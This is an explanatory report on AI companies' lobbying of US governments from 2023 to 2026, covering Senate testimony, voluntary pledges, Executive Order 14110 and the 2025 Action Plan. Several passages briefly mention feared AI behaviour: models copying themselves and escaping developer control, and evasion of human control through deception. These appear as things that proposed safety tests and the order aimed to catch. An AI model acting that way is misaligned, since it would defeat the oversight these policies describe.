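# How AI companies appeal to governments, and how leaders have responded

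## Who speaks to governments for AI companies, and how reception can be measured

Artificial intelligence companies, like other large businesses, lobby governments because governments can regulate them, buy from them and decide where they may sell. More unusually, some of their leaders have also told presidents, ministers and legislators that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe. Since 2023 they have asked for rules, opposed rules, offered pledges and at times refused government demands. Politicians' responses have ranged from new policy to punishment.

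A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An *appeal* is a message from a company, its chief or its staff that asks a political authority to act or not to act. *Reception* is what the authority does in response.

### The developers and the other industry voices

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It also loses a lot of money. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts its quarterly operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies keep their accounts differently.

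Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had revenue of about $17 billion in the same quarter. It went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record and ended the day with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Google develops its Gemini models through its subsidiary Google DeepMind, and it owns the chips, cloud service and search engine it uses with them. Unlike OpenAI, it can pay for AI out of its other businesses.

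Meta earns its money mainly from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and Pejic thinks its Llama models have little influence in the market. Meta still spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, now owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX's market value was about $1.95 trillion in November. The company sells launches to the US government, so Musk deals with Washington as both a supplier and an AI developer.

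Leaders also hear from companies further down the supply chain. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing and rely heavily on models that other companies train. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic.

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI models run on. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its forecast for the following quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A change in US or Chinese trade policy could therefore open a large market to Nvidia.

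Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia own stakes in many AI start-ups, so their returns depend more on the growth of the sector than on any one developer. A rule that a large company could easily afford to comply with might hurt the small ones in their portfolios.

Members' fees fund trade associations, which argue for positions the members share. They also let a company argue for a position without putting its own name to it. Eleven technology companies and their associations spent a total of $20 million on lobbying between January and March 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

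Employees are an unusual case because they speak with inside knowledge but have no authority to commit the company to anything. Many also hold shares in their employer, so a public warning can run against their own financial interest.

None of this shows whether a given appeal is sincere. A market leader may gain from rules that burden its rivals, and its chief executive may also believe the rules are necessary. The companies also disagree with each other about regulation.

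### The channels

Testimony before a legislature is the most visible way AI companies speak to governments. The exchange is public and transcribed, and a witness who lies to the US Congress commits a crime. Private meetings leave much less of a record, often only a calendar entry and whatever the participants choose to tell reporters.

Written submissions go mostly to agencies. A US agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, and respond to the significant ones. Essays and open letters address leaders and the public at the same time, and no official has to reply to them.

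A pledge, or *voluntary commitment*, is a public promise that companies make to a government and can break without legal penalty. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Lobbying, in the narrow American sense, means paying people to contact officials about laws and policies. Companies must report each quarter how much they spent and on which subjects, but not what their lobbyists said. From these filings, Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three had spent about $37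 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

Lobbying spending has grown steeply, but it is tiny for companies of this size. The $7.5 million is about five cents for every $1,000 of the three companies' most recent quarterly revenues. Any of them could spend ten times as much on lobbying without much strain, so a rise in spending is weak evidence of how badly a company wants something.

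Campaign spending is larger. US law bars corporations from giving directly to candidates for federal office, so the money goes to *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Some also goes to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. AI developers, along with executives and investors such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, gave over $180 million to such groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

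Officials often know far less about the technology than the companies do, and this is probably a bigger reason than money for taking their calls. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for expertise, and the dominant companies that can supply it have a stake in the answer. The article says this can lead to *regulatory capture*, in which regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves and not the public.

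The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whom the article quotes, also defines capture much more broadly, as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Nearly every successful appeal would count under that definition. The narrower one is much harder to meet, because somebody has to show that the rule served the company at the public's expense.

### Four messages

Companies send four main kinds of message through these channels, and a single speech can carry several of them.

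A *warning* is a statement to officials that AI may cause some harm, with or without a proposal. A *request for rules* is an appeal for the government to require something, such as safety tests before release. Companies can also request fewer or different rules, and several have asked for *preemption*, a federal law or order that blocks or overrides state laws on the same matter.

An *offer of self-regulation* is a promise to do voluntarily what a law might otherwise compel. The Accord is the clearest recent example. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Governments can want this arrangement as much as companies do. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised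 the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The fourth message is an *appeal to national advantage*, in which a company argues that the country will fall behind a rival, usually China, unless the government helps the company or leaves it alone. Nvidia makes this kind of argument for selling chips abroad.

What counts as success depends on the kind of appeal. A request for a specific rule is the easiest to check, because one can read the law to see whether it includes the rule. If a company gives a warning without a proposal, a president can fully agree with it and still change nothing. When a company asks the government to hold back, success may be a bill that never gets a vote, but the bill may have stalled for many other reasons.

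### The American offices and their powers

The same appeal can succeed in one office and be worthless in another, because the offices can do different things on their own.

The president can sign or veto bills, issue executive orders to direct federal agencies, and summon company chiefs to ask for pledges. The White House used two of these tools on 29 September 2026, when it issued an order on "super intelligence" alongside the Accord. An executive order must rest on powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted, so a president cannot just create a new licence for AI models and fine companies that lack one.

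The Commerce Department controls exports and can require a licence before a company ships advanced chips to another country. It also houses the government's AI testing centre, which it founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The centre built its work on voluntary agreements under which developers let government staff test their models. Its findings matter mainly through how other offices use them.

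As a customer, the Pentagon can award or cancel contracts and insist on terms of use. It can also make a *supply chain risk designation*, which can hurt a single company faster than any other power described here. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in defence contracts.

Only Congress can write new federal law, which requires the approval of both chambers and normally the president's signature. A committee needs much less agreement to hold a hearing, demand documents or embarrass a witness. By October 2026, members had introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, according to a count by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, cited by the Project On Government Oversight. The institute classed about half as aimed at reducing harms. But a single member can introduce a bill, and most bills never become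 law.

State governors sign or veto bills and direct state agencies. A large state's rules can in practice bind companies nationwide, since few developers would build a separate product for one state. Federal preemption is the main threat to that power, so companies that dislike state laws appeal to the federal government.

### Four measures of reception

*Words* are what the authority says about the appeal or its sender. A leader may repeat a warning, thank the company for it, or mock it. Words are the easiest response to find and to give.

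*Access* is whether the sender gets meetings, invitations or a seat on an advisory body. The heads of Anthropic and Google attended the White House meeting of 29 September 2026. Their attendance shows that the president wanted them there, perhaps to hear their views or perhaps to be photographed with them.

*Adoption in policy* is the extent to which the government did what the appeal asked. A voluntary commitment is weaker than an executive order, and an executive order, which the next president can revoke, is weaker than a statute with penalties. A government may also adopt the title of a proposal and drop its substance, so one has to compare the text of the policy with the text of the proposal.

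*Harms to the sender* are what the company suffers after its appeal, such as a lost contract, an investigation, a designation or a public attack by the president. Attributing these harms to the appeal requires the same care as attributing benefits, since a government may punish a company for something else.

The measures can conflict. A government may praise a company and meet with it often while ignoring all its requests, or it may adopt a company's idea while treating the company as an enemy.

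### Why a policy that follows an appeal need not result from it

In a hypothetical case, an agency's staff start writing a rule in January that would make AI developers report any theft of their models within 24 hours. They finish the draft in March and show it to nobody outside the agency. In April the head of an AI developer tells a Senate committee that the government should require companies to report such thefts. The agency publishes its rule in June, and newspapers report that the company got what it asked for.

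The agency did publish the rule in June, but it would have done so even if the chief had not testified in April. Someone who saw only the testimony and the rule would correctly score this as a success on adoption, but would be wrong to infer that the testimony influenced the agency.

A few changes to the story would lead to different mistakes. If the chief had heard about the draft from a friend at the agency and asked for the rule to look responsible, the policy would have caused the appeal. Or a theft in December might have alarmed both the agency and the company, with neither influencing the other. Or the chief might have asked for a 72-hour deadline, and the final rule might say 72 hours where the March draft said 24. The company would then have had no effect on whether the rule exists. It may well have affected what the rule requires, but only someone with the dated drafts could tell.

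Measurements can also understate a company's influence, because a company whose requests all fail on paper may have prevented something it liked even less.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Case records are transcripts, letters, orders and news reports arranged by date. They show who asked for what and what happened next. They can rule out influence when the decision came before the appeal, and make it plausible when officials change course soon after a meeting and explain the change in the company's terms. They seldom show more than that by themselves, for the reason the invented case illustrates.

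Spending records provide figures, but they don't establish that the money influenced policy. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, writes that the industry's spending on Donald Trump's incoming administration from late 2024 generated clear "returns" in policy influence. That may be right, but the Republican platform had already promised in July 2024 to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and donors like to give to politicians who agree with them.

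Election results raise the same problem. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries' super PACs in the 2026 midterms at $250 million. The sure winners they backed all won, but most of their money in competitive races went to losers. A win rate across all the races would make the super PACs look powerful, but it would mostly measure their skill at picking favourites. Donors can also come under pressure themselves. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs changed their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

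Interviews can reveal what documents leave out, such as who was in the meeting, which argument persuaded officials, and whether a draft already existed. But everyone involved has a reason to slant their account. Lobbyists exaggerate their influence to clients, and officials tend to play it down.

Text analysis compares the wording of what companies submitted with the wording of what governments adopted. It works best on public comments, where the proposal, the comments and the final rule all survive. Political scientists have used such comments for decades to study business influence on US agencies, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses the role of comments in bringing evidence before AI regulators. If a phrase appears in a company's comment and in the final rule but not in the proposal, that is some evidence that the company influenced the rule. However, other commenters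 may have suggested the same phrase, and text analysis misses conversations that left no written record.

Experiments are the only one of these methods that tests cause directly. A researcher randomly assigns people to read different messages, such as a warning about extinction or one about job losses, and then asks which policies they support. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the message. But the experiments don't closely match real appeals to governments. The participants are usually members of the public, occasionally legislators or their staff, and never presidents, and they face no consequences for supporting a rule in a survey.

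## Testimony, meetings and pledges under President Biden, 2023 to 2024

Frontier developers made most of their public appeals to President Biden's administration between May and October 2023, and most of the replies came in the same period. Biden's interest started a little earlier. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) describes how Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show him the technology. According to Quartz, they asked ChatGPT to explain a lawsuit to a first grader and then to write a Supreme Court brief. Prabhakar recalled Biden's first reaction as "Wow, I can't believe it could do that."

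### The White House meeting of 4 May 2023

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden dropped in and told them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," the Associated Press reported in *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*.

At this meeting, the government made most of the requests. The White House readout (2023) lists three subjects: more openness about AI systems, ways to test their safety, and protection against attackers. The chief executives agreed that safeguards needed more work and promised to keep talking to the administration. In a statement after the meeting, quoted by GovCon Wire, Harris said that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products.

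The companies' pledges in July covered all three subjects. The administration therefore had the outline of its policy before any of the testimony described below, although the companies may have helped shape it in private.

### Altman's request for a licensing agency

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. Fortune (2023) reported that he had dinner with dozens of lawmakers the night before, and that several told the broadcaster CNBC he had impressed them.

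In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability (Hendrix, 2023). He got more specific when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what they would do as king or queen for a day. Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful AI projects. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, including tests of whether they can copy themselves and escape their developer's control, with independent experts auditing the results.

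Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to train a model, but he would prefer to define the line by what a model can do, such as changing people's beliefs or behaviour, or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for later systems closer to artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do), not for the models of 2023.

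Many of the senators welcomed the call for regulation. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them." He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again." Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence, and Altman agreed. Peter Welch, a Democrat, said he had concluded that "we absolutely have to have an agency." The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of the idea.

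Others questioned whether a licensing agency would work. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that covered such a broad technology. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, warned that companies would "run circles" around a new agency that lacked money and scientists. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not want a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, through existing agencies.

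Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said, without mentioning extinction, that he most feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world."

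He also declined to support a pause. An open letter that spring had called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether the signatories were right. Altman said audits and safety standards mattered more than a "calendar clock pause", and Blumenthal and Booker also opposed a pause.

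### The charge that companies were choosing their own regulator

Senator Kennedy, perhaps half joking, asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations of other people, which meant that the head of the best-known developer would be suggesting who should police it.

Hawley said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate." He wanted Congress to let people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus worried about rules so burdensome that only the largest companies could comply. Such rules would look like action but mainly "keep out the little players."

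Altman had raised the same danger just before Marcus did. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that start-ups and open-source projects should have room to work. A threshold based on computing power fits that position, since small companies cannot afford to reach it, but a start-up would need a licence at about the time it became a serious rival to OpenAI. Altman also told Booker that having few developers at the frontier had some benefit, because the government would have fewer to watch.

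Blumenthal had heard many industries say they favoured rules and then object to every actual rule. He thought the willingness he saw that day was "genuine and authentic", and Marcus, a critic of the company, vouched for Altman's sincerity. Sincerity does not resolve Hawley's concern, because a sincere company can also capture an agency. Altman's position had also changed by May 2025, when he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

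### The extinction statement and Amodei's testimony

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of researchers.

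The sentence was much blunter than anything Altman had told the Senate two weeks earlier. It did not mention a law, an agency or a test, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it.

People outside the AI companies also had access to the administration. In June Biden met AI experts in San Francisco and told them he had "a lot to learn," according to the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents. In July Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders and rejected a "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public, according to the archive's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor, and Civil* (2023).

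Amodei testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He warned that AI could allow many more people to carry out a large biological attack. Making a biological weapon involves steps that are hard to learn from textbooks or search engines, and Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts to see whether AI models could fill them in. The models of 2023 could fill in some steps, but unreliably. Amodei told the senators that on current trends, models might fill in all of them within two or three years.

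He asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the finished models, and to require new models to pass safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before release. Because the science of testing was immature, he also asked it to fund research on measurement, particularly at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards.

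In September Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law in which an independent body would license developers of advanced models. It also included Hawley's idea of letting people sue. The framework never became law, but it was the closest Congress came to adopting Altman's request during Biden's presidency. The senators proposed licensing within four months of hearing Altman ask for it, so his testimony plausibly helped. Testimony from Marcus and other witnesses who had no company to protect plausibly helped too.

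### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July, four days before Amodei testified, seven companies made eight pledges to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. Apple followed in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the pledges in three groups. On safety, companies promised to have people try to make their models do harmful things (*red-teaming*), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. On security, they promised to protect their *model weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. On public trust, they promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images,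 report what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The government document listed a model making copies of itself among the dangers to test for. Altman had given Kennedy the same example in May, but his testimony may not be why it was included. The companies contributed to the text, and OpenAI was already testing for this danger before he testified.

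The terms of the pledges favored the companies. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, meaning GPT-4 and its rivals, so a company could sign without committing to anything on the products it was already selling. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. In both versions, companies intended to keep to the pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force.

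The White House presented the pledges as a first step and said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and "take decisive action to keep Americans safe." In August Prabhakar was helping to steer a policy that relied partly on the big companies' cooperation, according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023). But the White House did not set up any way to check whether the companies were keeping their pledges.

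### The Senate's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. With Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. The first, on 13 September, included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers.

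Schumer said afterwards that he had asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone in the room had raised a hand. Almost anyone could have said yes, because a role could mean anything from a research grant to a licensing agency. Hawley and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren objected to letting the richest people in the industry brief senators with the press shut out. Schumer's side replied that people speak more frankly in private. That is often true, but a private meeting also leaves no transcript to compare with what the senators later wrote.

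The four senators published their report, a "roadmap" for AI policy, in May 2024. They recommended that federal spending on non-defence AI research reach at least $32 billion a year. They also asked committees to work out when the government should require a model to be tested for risks before release. They did not propose a licensing agency, and they left the committees to write the bills. Congress had passed no broad AI safety law by the time Biden left office.

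### What entered Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, before the forums had finished. The order built on the companies' voluntary commitments, according to *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). It gave federal agencies tasks with deadlines of 90 to 365 days, on subjects from civil rights to the labelling of AI-generated content.

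The order also made part of the July pledges compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government when they were training one, how they were protecting its weights, and what their red-team tests had found.

The order defined these models by the dangers they could pose. The list covered help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. Officials could not easily tell in advance which models met that description, so until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the order used computing power as a stand-in:

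- Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning basic arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.
- Owners had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer.

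The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. The rule therefore targeted the next generation of models and exempted nearly everything then on the market, much as Altman had recommended.

Altman's answer to Ossoff closely matches the order's design. Both use a definition based on capabilities, with a computing threshold as the easy substitute. Altman did not give a number, so the order's figure probably came from elsewhere. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper whose writers included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, used 10^26 operations as an example. This suggests that the companies influenced the order's threshold, though perhaps not alone, since researchers outside the companies had also been promoting computing thresholds.

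The table compares the order with the main requests from the two chief executives' testimony.

| Request | What the order did |
|---|---|
| An agency to license powerful models (Altman) | Nothing |
| A threshold based on computing power or capabilities (Altman) | Used both, but only to decide who must report |
| Safety tests that a model must pass before release (Altman, Amodei) | Required developers to report test results, with no pass mark |
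| Independent audits or outside tests (Altman, Amodei) | Did not require them of developers |
| Better science of testing at NIST (Amodei) | Told NIST to write testing guidelines, without new money |

Under the order, a developer could report alarming test results and release the model the next day. Only Congress could have created a general licensing requirement that could block such a release. Licensing has since lost support in the executive branch as well. According to Lawfare, a draft order in 2026 expressly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing."

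### What moved the president, according to his aides

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone." The president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He worried about false images and sounds, so he made labelling a priority. He also wanted to stop scammers from using cloned voices on older people. Aides said he thought the government had acted too late on social media, a regret that half the senators at Altman's hearing had voiced.

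Reed also described a weekend at Camp David when Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. If Biden hadn't already been worried, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about." The film came out in July 2023, two months after Biden had warned the chief executives of "enormous danger", so at most it added to a concern he already had.

Labour and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, also lobbied the White House over harms AI was already causing. Biden's executive order has long passages on workers and discrimination, subjects that none of the company chiefs had made central to their appeals. Former President Obama's aides told ABC News that he helped with the plan and held his own meetings with industry leaders, according to Good Morning America.

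Aides tell such stories to make a president look engaged, and Reed's came out on the day Biden signed the order. They are still useful because they show what Reed emphasised. Biden questioned technology executives at several gatherings, but Reed's examples are things the president saw and heard for himself, and Reed did not credit Altman's testimony or the extinction statement. The companies' influence is easier to find in the technical parts of the order, where officials needed a workable definition, than in Biden's decision to act.

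### How well the companies kept their pledges

In a June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, still listed the commitments among the administration's achievements. Wang and colleagues later checked what the companies had done to fulfill them.

They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements arose because the pledges used vague phrases such as "advancing privacy".

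The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this pledge as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure can be right, since none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds. Companies did second worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half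 the companies made no models that generate either and got the points automatically.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its model weights well without saying so publicly, perhaps for good security reasons, and only one of the eight pledges was about public reporting. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Readers also cannot tell from the scores whether the pledges changed anything, because there is no record of what the companies would have done without them. OpenAI, for example, had already red-teamed GPT-4 before signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because the pledges fitted how they already worked.

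### The repeal

The reporting requirement did not last long enough to become routine. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made developers report every quarter, but had not finished it when Biden left office. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his inauguration day. The order had made some of the companies' voluntary commitments to Biden binding. Trump did not cancel the commitments themselves, so they formally remained in place.

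## Appeals to the second Trump administration in 2025

Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what the plan should contain. It received more than 10,000 responses, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published theirs.

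### From risk to competition with China

The companies knew what their readers cared about. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best and that anyone could download. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

OpenAI (2025) opened its letter of 13 March with a quotation from Trump's order. It described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for "freedom of intelligence", meaning freedom from both autocrats and "layers of laws and bureaucracy." The letter did not mention extinction, although Altman had signed the extinction statement less than two years earlier. It listed cyberattacks and biological weapons as risks that the government could help companies manage by sharing classified intelligence.

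Google complained in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that policymakers had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

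Anthropic (2025) also wrote about American "dominance", but it kept its warnings and presented them as matters of national security. It expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It also reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development.

OpenAI took DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that the American lead in AI was narrow. Anthropic tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. It concluded that the government needed to be able to test such models quickly.

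Trump's order and Vance's speech came before the letters, so the companies were adapting to the administration's priorities more than setting them. But Altman had already made a case similar to the letters' China argument in the *Washington Post* in July 2024, when Biden was president.

### What the companies asked for and what the Action Plan contained

Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that the companies disagreed on substance as well as tone. They differed most over state laws and chip exports.

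OpenAI proposed that companies could volunteer to work with a federal office that tested their models and, in return, get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. It counted 781 AI bills already proposed in the states that year. It argued that such laws helped China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. A footnote conceded that the White House could not grant this relief alone, because preempting state laws would need an act of Congress.

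Google asked for preemption without tying it to testing. Anthropic did not ask for preemption, and wanted the government to first improve its ability to test models. It thought that if the evidence then showed critical national security risks, developers, including Anthropic, should have to test for them.

The White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The table compares the plan with the main requests.

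| Request | Who asked | What the plan did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state laws on frontier AI | OpenAI, Google | Told agencies to limit some AI funding for states with burdensome rules | Partly adopted |
| Government testing for national security risks | All three | Gave the job to the Commerce Department's testing centre, in partnership with developers | Adopted, but already under way |
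| Compulsory testing if evidence shows critical risks | Anthropic | Nothing | Ignored |
| Stricter controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Promised better enforcement and new controls on parts for chip-making equipment, but did not mention Nvidia's H20 chip | Partly adopted |
| Help selling American AI abroad | OpenAI, Google | Created a programme to export packages of chips, models and software | Adopted |
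| Protection for training on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google | Nothing | Ignored |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | All three | Proposed new exemptions from environmental review and the use of federal land | Adopted, but already under way |
| A target of 50 extra gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | Set no target | Ignored |
| Sharing of intelligence on security threats | All three | Created a centre for sharing AI security threats | Largely adopted |
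| Faster government purchasing of AI | All three | Told agencies to give staff access to frontier models wherever useful | Adopted, but already under way |
| Better statistics on AI and jobs | Anthropic | Assigned studies to the government's statistical agencies | Adopted |

The plan endorsed much of what the three companies asked for, but mostly where they agreed with each other and the administration was already acting. The plan lists environmental rules that Trump had already changed. In January 2025, before any of the companies wrote to the government, Biden had ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres.

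Companies are more likely to have influenced the decision on the testing centre. It dated from Biden's presidency, and in early 2025 it looked likely to lose staff or close. Anthropic asked the White House to preserve it, and OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as the companies' single point of contact with the federal government. In June the Commerce Department renamed it and kept its work on national security testing, while the administration was scrapping much of Biden's AI policy. But officials may have had their own reasons for keeping the centre.

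The plan's threat-sharing centre also resembles Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic had suggested channels modelled on Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which already exist in industries such as banking, and the plan created an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center". But Google had also asked for more threat sharing, and with 10,000 responses, others could easily have suggested the same model. The new centre is also meant to serve critical infrastructure generally, whereas Anthropic was concerned with AI companies.

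On the day the plan came out, Anthropic said that many of its recommendations reflected the company's own submission. Some of its examples overstated the overlap. It credited the plan with telling the White House budget office to address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal AI adoption, but that wording comes from Anthropic's March letter and does not appear in the plan. Anthropic also welcomed a public inquiry into regulations that hinder AI, though its letter had asked only for an effort to clear obstacles to AI inside federal agencies. It did say that it had wanted more on transparency, specifically a requirement that leading developers publish their safety tests.

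Anthropic's letter did not mention copyright, but AI Progress (2025), a coalition that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sent a separate submission defending existing copyright law. Trump took the companies' side in a speech on the day the plan was released, saying that developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from, but his administration did not turn this position into policy. In a framework for Congress published on 20 March 2026, the White House (2026) said it believed that training on copyrighted material was legal but that the courts should decide.

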